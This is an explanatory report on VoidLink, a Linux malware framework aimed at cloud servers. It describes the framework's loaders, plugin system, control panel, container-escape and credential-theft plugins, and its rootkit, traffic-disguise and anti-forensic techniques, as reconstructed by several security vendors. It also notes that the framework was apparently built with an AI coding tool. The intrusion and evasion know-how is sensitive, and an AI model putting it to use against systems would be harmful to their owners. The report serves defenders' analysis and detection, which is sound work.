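# VoidLink: the design and capabilities of a Linux malware framework built for the cloud

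## What VoidLink is and how it was found

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux servers and cloud systems, meaning a set of malicious programs and control tools designed to work together and to be extended. Check Point Research, the research arm of the Israeli security company Check Point, described it publicly on 13 January 2026 under the name its developer had given it. *Unveiling VoidLink* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes its apparent goal as quiet, long-term access to Linux machines, especially those in the cloud, and the collection of data from them. The researchers called it "far more advanced than typical Linux malware". They linked it to developers with a Chinese affiliation, which they could not determine exactly, and had seen no sign of real infections.

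Check Point described VoidLink as modular, cloud-focused, stealthy and professional. The first three labels describe what the code does, so anyone with the files can check them, but "professional" describes the people behind it. Check Point changed its account of those people within a week, concluding on 20 January that a single developer had probably built the framework with an AI coding tool.

### Linux servers and the parts of an attack

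Few people use Linux on a desktop, but it runs most of the world's cloud infrastructure and internet services. Sprooten (2026) makes this point in *Articles by Remco Sprooten* and complains that security vendors and researchers still give most of their attention to Windows. A company that rents computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft is very often renting Linux machines. On the podcast Cybersecurity Today, one of the Check Point researchers explained why attackers are interested in them. The classic company network had a couple of Windows servers that managed logins and another that held the files. Now the interesting data sits on Linux servers scattered across cloud systems, not necessarily on the same network, and attackers have to adapt their tools to reach it. They also meet less resistance on Linux, because endpoint detection and response (EDR), the security software that watches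 a machine for suspicious behavior, is less common and less mature there than on Windows.

VoidLink is meant for use after an attacker has broken into such a server, with a stolen password or through a flaw in its software. This stage, called post-exploitation, includes exploring the machine, stealing credentials and moving on to other machines. The attacker first runs a loader, a small program that fetches and starts the implant. The implant runs on the compromised machine and carries out the operator's orders, which it receives from a command-and-control (C2) server. The same server receives the data the implant sends back. When the operator wants a function that the implant lacks, the implant can load a plugin, a separate piece of code that provides it. Check Point counted 37 plugins in VoidLink's control panel.

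An administrator who suspects a break-in will usually list the running programs, files and open network connections. A rootkit is software that removes the attacker's items from those lists. The most powerful kind works inside the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which controls hardware, memory and running programs. Ordinary listing tools get their information from the kernel, so a rootkit there can make an infected machine look clean.

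Much cloud software runs in containers, isolated packages that let many applications share one machine without interfering with each other. Docker is a common program for running containers, and Kubernetes manages large numbers of them. An implant inside a container can ordinarily reach only what that container can reach, unless the attacker finds a way out to the machine underneath. VoidLink has plugins that look for such a way out, which malware authors had rarely tried to do.

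### Cobalt Strike

Companies hire security professionals, known as red teams, to test their defenses by attacking them, and red teams need implants and C2 servers just as criminals do. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for this work. Operators extend its implant, Beacon, with Beacon Object Files, which are small pieces of compiled code that Beacon loads into memory when needed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Chinese-Made Malware Framework Targets Linux-Based Cloud Environments*, a news account of the January report, described Cobalt Strike as popular with both legitimate professionals and cybercriminals. Check Point's *VoidLink*, a shorter version of the findings for general readers, says ransomware groups have widely abused Cobalt Strike.

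Check Point's researchers thought that VoidLink's plugin system resembled Beacon's and was probably inspired by it. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, also put VoidLink in this family, alongside Cobalt Strike and lesser-known frameworks such as Manjusaka, Alchimist and SuperShell. This resemblance makes it harder to infer VoidLink's purpose from its features, because hired testers and criminals could use much the same code. Check Point suspected a commercial purpose because of the overall design and thorough documentation, but it left open whether the customer would be the legitimate testing market, the criminal underground or a single client.

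### The file that stood out

Two members of Check Point's cybercrime research team described the discovery to Jim Love, host of Cybersecurity Today, after the second report came out. The one who found VoidLink works in Vienna and had joined the company only a few months earlier. Before that, he had done penetration testing and red teaming, and had written malware to imitate attackers.

He was searching VirusTotal, a service where anyone can upload a file to have it checked by many antivirus engines. Researchers also use it to look for new malware. Most malware targets Windows, so he wanted to find something interesting for Linux. One of his search rules picked out files with rootkit components. It found a few samples a day, mostly dull open-source malware that somebody had compiled and uploaded.

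In December 2025 one file was different. He first noticed that it was written in Zig, a fairly new language for low-level software that malware authors seldom choose. The cloud-security company Sysdig later called VoidLink the first known Chinese-language malware in Zig. The unusual language was a good reason to look more closely, and he found many modules and a plugin system with its own programming interface. Some modules identified cloud providers, and others helped an intruder move between containers. There were several rootkits, where he would have expected one at most. The implant also checked for EDR products and tried to evade them, which is routine in Windows malware but unusual on Linux.

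He told Love that the framework contained no new techniques, but was very well engineered and had a lot of features. On his account, "advanced" means breadth and workmanship more than invention. Sysdig would claim one exception, in the way the framework prepares its rootkits.

The file also contained a line of text identifying it as VoidLink version 3.0. This suggested to the researcher that it was a large framework, already in its third iteration, that he had never heard of, and he concluded that he had found something significant. The inference was natural but weak, because a developer can choose any version number.

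Like most implants, the file contained the address of its C2 server, and the researcher found he could download newer versions of the malware from that server. Each day's version had more features than the last, and he could barely keep up as he wrote notes for a technical analysis.

Check Point Research had few samples at this stage. Its January report lists nine files at the end, two loaders and seven implants. Many of the files still had their debug symbols, which record the programmer's own names for each function. Malware developers normally strip these before release, because they let an analyst open the program in a decompiler and read what each part is for. Check Point took the leftover symbols, and how quickly the samples changed, as signs of work in progress rather than a finished tool in wide use.

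Nobody knows who uploaded the first file. Love asked whether its presence on VirusTotal meant that someone was already using it, and the researcher said it did not. Malware developers often upload their own work to see how many antivirus engines flag it, then revise it until fewer do. A victim or someone who found the file online could also have submitted it. The timing fits a developer's test a little better, though it doesn't settle the question. Check Point Research wrote in its second report, *VoidLink* (2026), that a compiled version was on VirusTotal by about 4 December, roughly a week after the project seems to have begun. That start date has since been questioned.

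Before leaving for a two-week Christmas holiday, the researcher gave the server's address to Check Point's threat intelligence team and asked them to watch it. He hoped that no one else would publish first. By the time he returned, his colleagues had got into the control panel and had the source code, the 37 plugins and the project's documentation. The developer had briefly left the panel accessible without a login. The server also had an open directory, a misconfiguration that lets any visitor list and download the files in it.

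A compiled file can show what a program does, but it is a poor guide to who wrote it, how many people were involved or how long they took. The exposed server held documents on those questions. The first report already included some material from the server, showing the panel's screens and citing the documentation as evidence of commercial intent. The documentation described three teams of developers, and the researchers told Love that they had at first believed it.

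### Six reports and what each worked from

Sysdig published its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) on 16 January, three days after Check Point's analysis. Sysdig's researchers did not have the planning documents, but they reverse-engineered the compiled programs to see how the loaders, the rootkits and their controls worked. One variant of the implant contained rootkit source code with the developer's comments in Chinese, so they could read some of the code as it was originally written.

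Check Point Research based its second report, published on 20 January, on those documents: development plans, coding rules, test reports and files that the AI coding tool had generated automatically, together with the source code. No other publisher has described similar planning documents, so the detailed account of how VoidLink was written depends heavily on Check Point's reading of them.

Two more analyses came out in February, a day apart. Rhys Downing wrote the earlier one, *VoidLink*, for Ontinue, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* dates it to 9 February. *VoidLink* examines a single implant, whose published digital fingerprint matches one of the seven implants on Check Point's list, so the analysis covers a file that was already known.

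Cisco Talos's post is dated 10 February. Talos studied VoidLink through a group of attackers it tracks as UAT-9921 and a number of victims it knows of, some of them from before the date Check Point gives for the start of development. The earlier reports could show what VoidLink was able to do, but they had not observed anyone using it.

Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, published *Illuminating VoidLink* after Check Point's second report, which it discusses. The analysis draws on a dump of source code, compiled files and deployment scripts for the rootkit components, including at least four successive generations of them. Elastic attributed the dump to the same Chinese-speaking developer or group, based on matching comments in the code and the use of Alibaba Cloud servers.

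The six reports, from five companies, are therefore not fully independent of one another. Sysdig and Ontinue confirmed and extended Check Point's account of the compiled malware. Talos contributed its own material on how the malware has been used, and Elastic did so on the history of VoidLink's rootkits.

All five companies also sell security products or services. Check Point ended its January report by naming two products that protect against VoidLink. Sysdig listed the detection rules that Sysdig Secure customers already had, and Talos gave the signatures Cisco's tools use to recognize the malware. Love told his guests that his listeners are always suspicious of vendors, though he considers the vendors' research teams largely independent of sales. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to some of the companies' claims than to others. If one company misdescribes what a file does,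 a competitor with the same file can say so. A competitor cannot check in the same way whether VoidLink is "advanced", as Check Point called it, or "defense contractor grade", as Talos called it in February.

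## How the core program, plugins and control panel fit together

Software is modular when people can add, swap or remove functions without changing the core program. For example, installing an ad blocker adds a function to a web browser without changing the browser's own code. A program that isn't modular can have just as many features, but if its developers built them all into one file, adding another means releasing a new version of the whole program, which every user then has to install.

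To replace a program on somebody else's server, an attacker has to deliver a large file, stop the old copy and start the new one, and can lose access or attract attention at any of those steps. With a modular implant, the attacker sends only the missing piece. In its account of VoidLink for general readers, Check Point wrote that operators can load, swap or remove plugins on demand, and that developers can add capabilities over time while the core implant stays the same.

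Check Point Research describes VoidLink's plugins as separate files that the implant loads while it is running, and says an operator can upload new ones through the control panel. It gives no detail on how an operator removes a plugin. Some of VoidLink's functions are built into the implant itself, which makes them harder for an operator to replace.

### From the loader to the core

An infection starts with a loader that fetches a second loader, which then fetches the implant. Check Point Research describes this as a two-stage loader, while Sysdig counts the implant as a third stage. Sysdig measured each loader at about 9 kilobytes and the implant at 1.2 megabytes.

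Sysdig thinks the developer kept the initial loader simple on purpose, because small files attract less scrutiny and leave fewer traces. The loader that fetches the implant can resume an interrupted download, which is useful for a file of that size. It downloads whatever implant is on the server, so a developer can update the implant without changing the loader.

Once the implant is running, its core, which Check Point Research called conventional, keeps track of the implant's overall state, communicates with the C2 server and carries out the tasks it receives. The core communicates through a protocol that the developer named VoidStream, which encrypts and reads messages in the same way whether they travel as web traffic or through less obvious channels. The implant can therefore change channels without changing how it handles orders.

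In Ontinue's analysis, Rhys Downing found that the core starts by setting up a registry of its components and then loads four of them. A task router passes each order to the component that handles it. A stealth manager handles evasion, an injection manager handles code execution, and a debugger detector looks for signs that an analyst is examining the program.

Downing describes every component as an independent plugin within that shared registry. Check Point Research calls the parts embedded in the implant "modules" and reserves "plugin" for code loaded from outside at run time. Its usage fits the definition of modularity better, because an operator would need a new implant to change a core part such as the task router. The core is modular only in the sense that the developer organized its code into separate parts.

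VoidLink grew rapidly in December 2025, and each day's new features came in a new build of the malware. The developer was therefore extending VoidLink at least partly by rebuilding it. The plugin system allows functions to be added without changing the core, but that doesn't mean most of them were added that way.

The core is also partly tied to specific plugins. Downing found that when the implant detects that it is inside a container, it loads escape plugins that its code refers to by name. Anyone who removed or renamed those plugins would have to change the core to match.

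The code also has a few numbering inconsistencies where its parts meet. The implant's startup messages label its steps as phases numbered up to eight, but there is no Phase 7, and two different functions are labeled Phase 5. Downing attributed the gaps to an AI tool that had written the code in response to separate prompts. The rootkit accepts orders through two interfaces, which swap the numbers of two commands. Sysdig inferred from this that the developer had worked on the code for each interface independently. Neither analyst reported that these inconsistencies stopped anything from working.

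The developer can also revise the kernel rootkit without replacing the implants. In the main version that Sysdig studied, the implant requests the rootkit from the server. Sysdig also found a larger variant, at 1.9 megabytes, that has the rootkit built in, so this flexibility is reduced.

### The plugin interface

VoidLink's core provides a plugin interface, which is a set of functions that plugins can call under fixed rules. For example, a plugin that lists the user accounts on a server can use the core's functions to read files and send its findings to the operator. Each plugin can therefore contain only the code for its own job.

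VoidLink's core prepares a table of these functions when it starts. According to Check Point Research, plugins can use them to read files, open network connections, run other programs, find routines in the system's shared libraries and write messages to the operator's console. The interface also bypasses a layer of the system where security tools often watch for such requests, so any plugin that uses it is partly hidden without extra work by the plugin's author.

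Fixed rules for how the parts communicate also let a developer write them in different languages. Cisco Talos reports that VoidLink's implant is in Zig, its plugins are in C and its server is in Go. Check Point's second report describes the same division in the leaked development plan, with a Core Team working in Zig, an Arsenal Team in C and a Backend Team in Go. The plan also had separate documents for interface specifications and message formats, so whoever did the work could write each part without much attention to the inside of the others.

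Check Point Research compared this interface with Cobalt Strike's because the two work in much the same way. Both give plugins a table of the implant's own functions and load plugins as object files, which are compiled code that does not yet form a complete program. According to Sysdig's analysis, the name of VoidLink's interface includes "Beacon", which is also the name of Cobalt Strike's implant. This hints at a connection, but the name alone is weak evidence because security people also use "beaconing" for any implant's regular check-ins with its server.

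Cobalt Strike's documentation page *Beacon Object Files* describes two advantages of this design for operators. Cobalt Strike's older methods of adding a function started a new process for each action and injected code into it, which defenders could notice. A Beacon Object File runs inside the existing Beacon process. It is also much smaller. For example, a tool for gaining higher privileges on Windows takes up more than 100 kilobytes in an older format and less than 3 as a Beacon Object File. The smaller size helps when the implant communicates over a slow channel, and VoidLink supports some slow channels.

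The drawback of running a plugin inside the implant is that a plugin crash can also crash the implant, and the operator then loses access to the machine. Cobalt Strike's documentation therefore advises users to write such plugins carefully. It also says they should finish quickly, because Beacon can do nothing else while one is running, and recommends another method for long jobs. VoidLink's plugins include an interactive terminal and a port forwarder, both of which an operator might leave running for hours. Check Point Research does not explain how VoidLink handles long-running plugins, or whether a faulty plugin can crash its implant too.

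Similar plugin systems are not rare in tools of this kind. NetSPI's *The Things We Think and Do Not Say*, a post by a penetration-testing company, traces Beacon Object Files to version 4.1 of Cobalt Strike, released in 2020. It calls support for them a cornerstone of any modern C2 platform, but adds that complex ones become difficult to maintain. *Enhancing Command & Control Capabilities* (Schmidt, 2025), a thesis at a German university of applied sciences, explored how to bring them to an implant for Mythic, an open-source framework that lacked built-in support. By 2025, anyone designing a framework therefore had a well-known model to follow. VoidLink's developer made a sensible choice, but it is little evidence of how skilled or well funded that developer was.

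### The control panel

The operator controls VoidLink from a web panel. S2W, a South Korean security company that analyzed VoidLink in February 2026, divided it into a command-and-control (C2) server, plugins and a core. The panel is the server's user interface, and its text is in Chinese. Check Point Research found that its layout resembles those of other C2 products, with a sidebar that sorts the pages into three groups.

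The Dashboard group has the pages an operator would use most, for listing implants, opening a terminal on a chosen machine and building new implants. The Attack group has a page for each kind of post-exploitation work, from reconnaissance to wiping evidence. Infrastructure covers files, network tunnels, plugins and the task queue. Talos also found user accounts with different permission levels.

The builder lets an operator make a variant of the implant for a particular job by choosing its capabilities, how cautiously it behaves and how often it contacts the server. More frequent contact makes orders take effect sooner but gives defenders more traffic to notice. The operator can change all of these settings while the implant is running.

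The operator uses the panel's plugin page to select plugins and send them to compromised machines. Check Point Research found this page the most interesting part of the panel. It is the most relevant part to VoidLink's modularity because it also accepts plugins that the operator has written or obtained elsewhere. A VoidLink customer could add private tools without seeing the core's source code.

The panel is probably not the only way to control an implant, because the implant depends on the communication protocol more than on any one server program. Talos found that UAT-9921, the group it has seen using VoidLink, had tools that communicate with implants without the C2 server. Talos took this as a sign that the group had inside knowledge of the protocol.

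Talos also says that VoidLink can compile plugins on demand for different versions of Linux. Sysdig described on-demand compiling only for the rootkits, and the plugins that Check Point Research examined were already compiled, so it is hard to tell how much of the plugin collection works this way. Talos considers the feature important. It expects future implants to request tools that nobody has written yet, such as a reader for a particular database, and an AI agent on the server to research and prepare them while the operator continues working. VoidLink has no such agent. Talos presents this as an easy next step for a framework that can already compile on request, but compiling is a small part of the work. It is harder to write a new tool that works on an unfamiliar machine and to test it without crashing the implant.

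### What the plugins do

Check Point Research sorts the plugins into six categories, which differ a little from the headings in the panel.

- **Reconnaissance** plugins describe the machine and its surroundings, including its users, running programs, disks and network.
- **Container** plugins explore Docker and Kubernetes and look for ways out to the machine or cluster underneath.
- **Credential** plugins collect passwords, keys and access tokens from the places where people and programs keep them.
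- **Movement and utility** plugins let the operator manage files, run a terminal, route traffic through the machine and spread to others.
- **Persistence** plugins make the implant start again after a reboot or when other programs start.
- **Anti-forensics** plugins edit logs, command histories and file dates to remove traces of the intrusion.

Talos considers the plugins standard for a framework of this type, but finds it unusual that many of them suit Linux desktops as well as servers. One plugin, for example, steals passwords and cookies from Chrome and Firefox, and people rarely browse the web on a server. Check Point Research suggested that the framework targets desktops because developers and administrators often have direct access to cloud systems from their own computers, so an attacker who compromises one may also get into the cloud.

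### Thirty-seven plugins, or twenty-eight

VoidLink has more than 30 plugins according to the summary of the January report, and the control panel showed 37. The researchers had all 37 files, but the report's appendix, which is meant to list every plugin they analyzed, has 35 entries and doesn't account for the other two.

According to the 35 descriptions, some of these plugins do very little. One is a test plugin that does nothing. Two have "hello" in their names, the usual label for a programmer's first trial of a new system, and report only basic details such as the machine's name and the current user. Check Point Research judged that another would not work. Three functions have both an ordinary and a stealthy version: collecting the keys for remote logins, scanning for open ports and identifying the services behind them. For two of these pairs, the appendix describes both versions in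 the same words.

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Plugins shown in the control panel | 37 |
| Plugins listed in the appendix | 35 |
| Leaving out the plugin that does nothing | 34 |
| Leaving out the two "hello" plugins | 32 |
| Leaving out the one judged not to work | 31 |
| Counting each ordinary and stealthy pair once | 28 |

The result is 28 distinct functions: eight for reconnaissance, six for credentials, five for movement and utilities, and three each for containers, persistence and removing traces. Another reader might reasonably include a "hello" plugin, or count a stealthy version as a separate function, and get about 30. Either way, "more than 30" is accurate for the number of files but slightly overstates the number of things an operator can do.

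The plugin that would not work was meant to gain higher privileges by exploiting Dirty Pipe, a known Linux flaw. The other privilege-escalation plugin in the appendix is for Kubernetes. An attacker with limited rights on an ordinary Linux server would therefore have found a privilege-escalation heading in the panel, but no working plugin for that situation among the 35.

The plugin count depends on how the developer divided up the work. VoidLink's file manager counts as one plugin, though it can browse, upload, download, create, rename and delete files. If the developer had written a separate plugin for each of those six actions, the panel would have shown 42 plugins instead of 37, but VoidLink would have been no more capable. A buyer or defender would therefore learn almost nothing from comparing its total with another framework's.

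The plugin count overstates the variety of the plugins, and it also leaves out what the core does by itself, including some of the implant's more serious abilities. SecurityWeek listed process injection, which means running code inside another program, among the activities that the 37 plugins allow. Its list closely follows the pages in the panel's Attack group. But none of the 35 plugins in the appendix is described as performing process injection, and Ontinue found the injection manager in the core.

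The plugin count measures how many plugin files the panel offered when the researchers looked. The plugin system probably works, since the developer has loaded dozens of separate files through one interface. The 28 functions cover most of what an intruder would want to do after breaking in.

### Unfinished parts

Check Point Research thought that most components in the latest samples were nearly complete and that the server and panel already worked together. The page where an operator would choose plugins still listed the test plugins, which is consistent with a framework that was nearly but not fully finished. A developer needs them to check that loading works, but a customer would have no use for them.

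The largest unfinished piece was a peer-to-peer network, or mesh, between implants. Ordinarily each implant contacts the C2 server directly, which is impossible on a machine without an internet connection. In a mesh, infected machines relay messages through one another until the messages reach a machine with internet access. An operator could then control machines deep inside a company's network through a single machine at its edge.

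Accounts of VoidLink's mesh feature differ, even within the January report. The introduction says that VoidLink can form a mesh, but the technical section says that the samples contain methods for one that the developer had not fully implemented. Four weeks later, Talos listed the mesh among VoidLink's capabilities and explained how one implant can serve as a gateway for others. The developer may have finished it in the meantime. However, Talos doesn't describe seeing it in operation, so the technical section, which is more specific, is safer to rely on for the samples that Check Point Research had.

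A Windows version is more doubtful. Talos found what it calls clear indications that someone had compiled the main implant for Windows and that this version could also load plugins, but it could not obtain a sample. The same post says that VoidLink does not currently support Windows. Both statements could be true if the Windows implant was an experiment or a private build. Talos points out that most frameworks support several operating systems from early on, and a developer hoping to sell VoidLink would have had a good reason to try building a Windows version. The five companies have published details only of implants that run on Linux.

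## What makes it a cloud-focused tool

VoidLink's known implants run on Linux, so they can run on Linux servers that companies rent from Amazon or Google. Almost any Linux malware can do the same, so this ability alone does little to distinguish VoidLink as cloud malware. Cisco Talos points out that Linux is also common in internet-connected devices and critical infrastructure.

Some malware checks which cloud it is running in. *Vmcloudoor* (2026), an analysis published in November by the French security company ExaTrack, describes a Linux backdoor that does this. The backdoor recognizes machines rented from three Chinese providers (Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei) and disguises itself as the provider's management software. On any other machine, it uses a generic disguise.

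Other attackers target cloud services directly. They might use a stolen key to copy a company's stored files, or take over a cluster, a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together. A post on Cisco's corporate blog gives two examples, ShadowRay 2.0 and the TeamPCP worm, in which intruders seized Kubernetes systems and large groups of AI processors and used them to spread to more machines.

VoidLink detects which cloud it is running in, and a few of its functions act on Kubernetes. It seems to do much less to cloud providers' own services. None of the 35 plugins that Check Point Research described starts new cloud machines, copies files from cloud storage or changes the permissions on a customer's account. An operator with the right stolen key might not need such a plugin, though, because the providers' ordinary tools can do all of this.

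### "Cloud-first" and "cloud-native"

Check Point Research called VoidLink "cloud-native" in the title of its January report and "cloud-first" in the text, without defining either term. In the software industry, "cloud-native" usually describes applications designed to run in containers, often as many small services under Kubernetes. VoidLink's implant is a single compiled program that also runs on a Linux machine in an office, so it is not cloud-native in that sense.

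Check Point's version for general readers uses the term differently. It contrasts VoidLink with older malware that developers later adapted for the cloud, and says VoidLink's developers seem to have had the cloud in mind from the beginning. This claim about the project's history is harder to check than a list of features, because a program with cloud functions looks much the same whether its developer wrote them first or last. Check Point's second report says the project probably grew out of a small existing codebase, but doesn't say whether that code had any cloud functions.

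Talos used the more modest term "cloud-aware", which fits the published evidence better. The term means only that the implant works out where it is running and gathers more information from there.

Cisco used stronger wording on its blog than Talos did, even though Talos is part of Cisco. It repeated "cloud-first" and added that VoidLink was not a repurposed penetration-testing tool, whereas Check Point Research had not ruled out a link with legitimate testing. The blog post also promotes Hypershield, a Cisco product that protects Kubernetes, so Cisco had a commercial reason to stress the cloud.

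### Recognizing the provider

The large cloud providers run services that give each rented machine information about itself, such as its identity, type and region. Ordinary software uses these services, and so does VoidLink's implant. Check Point Research found that the implant recognizes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud, and that the developer planned to add Huawei, DigitalOcean and Vultr.

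The full list would cover five American and three Chinese providers, so it gives little hint of which country's companies the developer had in mind. Talos also saw no specific targeting, since VoidLink recognizes many clouds and its users scanned whole blocks of network addresses.

Ontinue's own analysis confirmed that the implant recognizes all five providers. Sysdig confirmed four, and its table of detection methods leaves out Microsoft. The table is probably incomplete, because two other companies found that the implant recognizes Microsoft's cloud, and Sysdig doesn't say otherwise.

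There is less evidence about what the implant does once it has recognized a provider. Check Point Research says the implant tailors its behavior to its surroundings, and Ontinue says it picks suitable ways of hiding and staying on the machine for each provider, but neither gives an example of it behaving differently on Amazon's cloud than on Google's. ExaTrack was much more specific about Vmcloudoor, describing each of its four disguises and when the program uses it. For VoidLink, it is safer to assume only that the operator learns where the machine is and what type it is, which would help in deciding whether the machine is worth more time.

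### Containers and the machine underneath

VoidLink's response to containers is better documented. When the implant detects Docker or Kubernetes, it loads its escape plugins. According to Ontinue, it does the same for Podman, an alternative to Docker.

Suppose an online shop runs its website, payment service and customer database in three containers on one machine. An attacker who breaks into the website's container can read the website's files, but container isolation should keep the payment service and the database out of reach. The attacker may also lose access quickly, because companies often replace containers, for example when they release a new version of a website, and an implant disappears with the old container.

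An attacker who reaches the machine underneath can access all three containers and can stay when the shop replaces one. MITRE ATT&CK's *Escape to Host*, an entry in a widely used catalog of attack techniques, lists similar benefits, including lasting access, movement to other systems and a place to set up a command-and-control channel. MITRE D3FEND's *Escape to Host*, the matching entry in a related catalog for defenders, says that containers should "in principle" be isolated from the machine.

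The isolation sometimes fails. Cisco's blog cites a flaw called NVIDIAScape, which let an attacker take full control of the underlying machine and potentially exposed 37% of cloud environments. No published analysis connects VoidLink with that flaw.

Three of the plugins on Check Point Research's list are for this kind of work:

- The Docker plugin checks for known ways out of a container and tries them.
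- One Kubernetes plugin lists the parts of the cluster that the implant can reach.
- Another looks for ways to leave the container or gain more privileges, and reports any that it finds.

Kubernetes gives many containers a token, a credential that lets the software inside communicate with the cluster's control system. Ontinue found that the implant looks for these tokens and warned that they can give access to a whole cluster. The access each token gives depends on the permissions administrators have attached to it. These tokens and the two Kubernetes plugins let VoidLink act on a cloud system as well as recognize one.

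It is unclear how well the plugins work. Sysdig thinks they mostly look for configuration mistakes, such as overly broad permissions, but it qualifies its lists of those mistakes with the word "likely". If so, the plugins would achieve little against carefully configured containers. Check Point Research, Sysdig and Ontinue do not describe a successful escape. Sysdig was still particularly concerned about companies that rely on containers as their main barrier between applications.

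### Credentials that open other systems

Servers often have to log in to other systems, such as a database or backup storage, when nobody is there to type a password. Administrators therefore store keys and passwords on the server, and an attacker who controls the server can copy them. A copied key usually works just like the original, so breaking into one server can give the attacker access to several others.

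One VoidLink plugin automatically tries to log in to each machine that the server already has a record of, slowly enough to avoid attention. Other plugins and the implant itself collect credentials for the operator to use, including some for Git, the program that most developers use to record and share changes to source code.

| What VoidLink collects | What it may open |
|---|---|
| Keys for remote logins | Other servers that accept the same key |
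| Git credentials | A company's source code |
| Access keys and tokens in program settings | Cloud storage, databases and other online services |
| Kubernetes tokens | The control system of a cluster |
| Browser passwords and cookies | Websites where the user has an account |
| Secrets in the system's keyring | Whatever the user has saved passwords for |
| Scrambled passwords of local accounts | Those accounts, if the attacker can recover the passwords |

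Ontinue also found that the implant searches the histories of typed commands, where people sometimes leave a password by accident.

Most of these credentials are not specific to the cloud. Ontinue's detailed findings on cloud credentials are narrower than its summary, where it says that VoidLink harvests credentials across all five providers. It lists specific credentials only for Amazon, and the implant does not check every place where a server might have them. The items listed for Google identify a project and a region, and would not let anyone log in. For Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, Ontinue describes only how the implant recognizes the provider.

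However, Ontinue studied a single implant, and plugins can add to what an implant collects. Check Point Research describes a plugin that searches program settings for access keys and tokens of any kind, so it could find a key for any cloud provider stored there. VoidLink can therefore steal cloud credentials, but the evidence that it steals them for all five clouds is much weaker than the evidence that it recognizes those clouds.

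### Software engineers as possible targets

VoidLink collects both cloud and Git credentials, so Check Point Research suggested that its operators might target software engineers, possibly for espionage or a future supply-chain attack. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker alters software before it reaches its users, who then install the malicious code because they trust the supplier.

An engineer's computer would be a good starting point for either purpose. It may have keys to the company's cloud systems, credentials for changing its source code and a browser already logged in to both. The head of Check Point's cybercrime research team said on Cybersecurity Today that VoidLink's cloud functions stood out partly because they could make software developers a target. He said such functions are uncommon even in Windows malware, but that the team had not really known from its first analysis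 who the victims might be.

The inference that VoidLink targets engineers is reasonable, but no single piece of evidence for it is specific to them. Remote-login keys are common on servers, and so are Git credentials, because many companies have servers that fetch and build code automatically. Browser data is a better sign of interest in people's own computers, but criminals steal browser passwords from everyone. Together, the three are stronger evidence, since an engineer's computer is one of the few places where an attacker could expect to find them all.

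None of the listed plugins alters source code or publishes a software package, so an operator who wanted to mount a supply-chain attack would have to do that separately with the stolen credentials. Check Point Research described such attacks only as a possible future use.

Attacks with other malware later in 2026 made the general concern more plausible. In July, CNews' *Многофункциональный троян под Linux атакует разработчиков* (2026), a Russian news report, described Quasar Linux, which attacks developers and combines a rootkit, a backdoor, network reconnaissance and information theft. Only four antivirus products recognized it at the time. In August, The Hacker News' *14 Trojanized npm Packages Drop RedC2 4.0 Linux Backdoor With AI-Assisted C2* (2026) reported a supply-chain attack through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Programs that loaded one of the 14 tampered packages on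 Linux also started a backdoor that could steal credentials. Neither report is evidence about VoidLink's operators.

### Plugins for desktop computers

Talos remarked on VoidLink's many desktop plugins, which seem odd in a cloud tool. Check Point's own publications differ on whether VoidLink targets desktop computers. The version for general readers says that VoidLink aims at cloud infrastructure "rather than targeting individual endpoints", meaning the computers that people use. The technical report includes developers' and administrators' workstations among the targets, which fits better with a plugin that steals browser data.

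The 28 distinct functions in the plugin list roughly indicate VoidLink's focus. Three are specific to containers, and two, the theft of browser data and of keyring secrets, are mainly useful on desktops. The other 23 would be useful on almost any Linux machine, and none is specific to one cloud provider. Talos doesn't name the plugins it counted as desktop plugins, which may include some of those 23.

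The desktop plugins fit a cloud focus if the operator uses them to reach a company's servers. They would be equally useful to someone who only wanted the passwords on one computer, so they aren't evidence of which purpose the developer had in mind. On the published evidence, VoidLink is a general Linux framework with an unusual number of functions for recognizing clouds and escaping containers.

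## How it hides and how defenders can detect it

VoidLink's implant hides on the machine, disguises its network traffic, resists analysis and removes traces of the intrusion. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. For example, VoidLink can make its traffic look like ordinary web browsing, but the researcher who found it told Cybersecurity Today that its server's reply to a web request identified the server as the VoidLink C2 server.

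### Four aims

On an infected machine, VoidLink's rootkits can hide themselves and the implant's programs, files and network connections, Check Point Research found. Some hiding starts earlier, with the loaders. Sysdig reports that they run under names that normally belong to the kernel's background tasks and start the implant in memory without saving it as a file, so a disk scan at that point would not find it.

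A rootkit on one machine cannot hide the implant's traffic to its server from equipment elsewhere on the network, so VoidLink tries to make that traffic look normal. Check Point Research reports that requests and stolen files can resemble images, the pages and scripts of a website, or an application's routine exchanges with an online service. Messages can also travel through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, or ICMP, which machines use to test whether they can reach one another. One component measures how busy the machine is and schedules the implant's contact with the server accordingly, allowing for working hours and quiet periods.

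ICMP gives the operator a second way to control the rootkit. Sysdig found that this channel works even when the main one is blocked. According to Elastic Security Labs, it opens no port and sends no reply, so an administrator looking for unexpected open ports would not notice it.

To resist analysis, VoidLink looks for debuggers, the tools that analysts use to examine a program as it runs. It also checks whether anyone has altered its code in memory, and it can keep parts of that code encrypted until it needs them, so that memory scanners are less likely to recognize them. If it detects tampering, it deletes itself, which ends the operator's access to the machine but may leave investigators without a sample. Several security companies have still managed to analyze VoidLink, helped by the developer's own function names in many of the files.

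The fourth aim is to leave little evidence for investigators. VoidLink clears logs and command histories. It also deletes the files it placed on the machine, overwriting them with random data so that forensic tools cannot recover them. Sysdig found that a single remote command can start a similar cleanup, which ends with the malware deleting itself.

Malware can reveal itself by deleting evidence. In a guide to detecting Linux rootkits, Elastic Security Labs recommends alerts for deleted logs and cleared command histories. It gives the example of Singularity, a rootkit whose installation script uses a tool that few Linux systems normally run to overwrite files, which makes the deletion more thorough but easier to notice. VoidLink may not trigger the same alert, but missing logs on a busy server are a good reason to investigate.

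### Adaptive stealth

Check Point Research calls adaptive stealth one of VoidLink's core principles. When the implant starts, it looks for security products and for settings that protect the kernel against attack. It reports what it finds to the operator, calculates a risk score for the machine, and uses that score to suggest a way of avoiding detection. Other parts of the framework then adjust their behavior.

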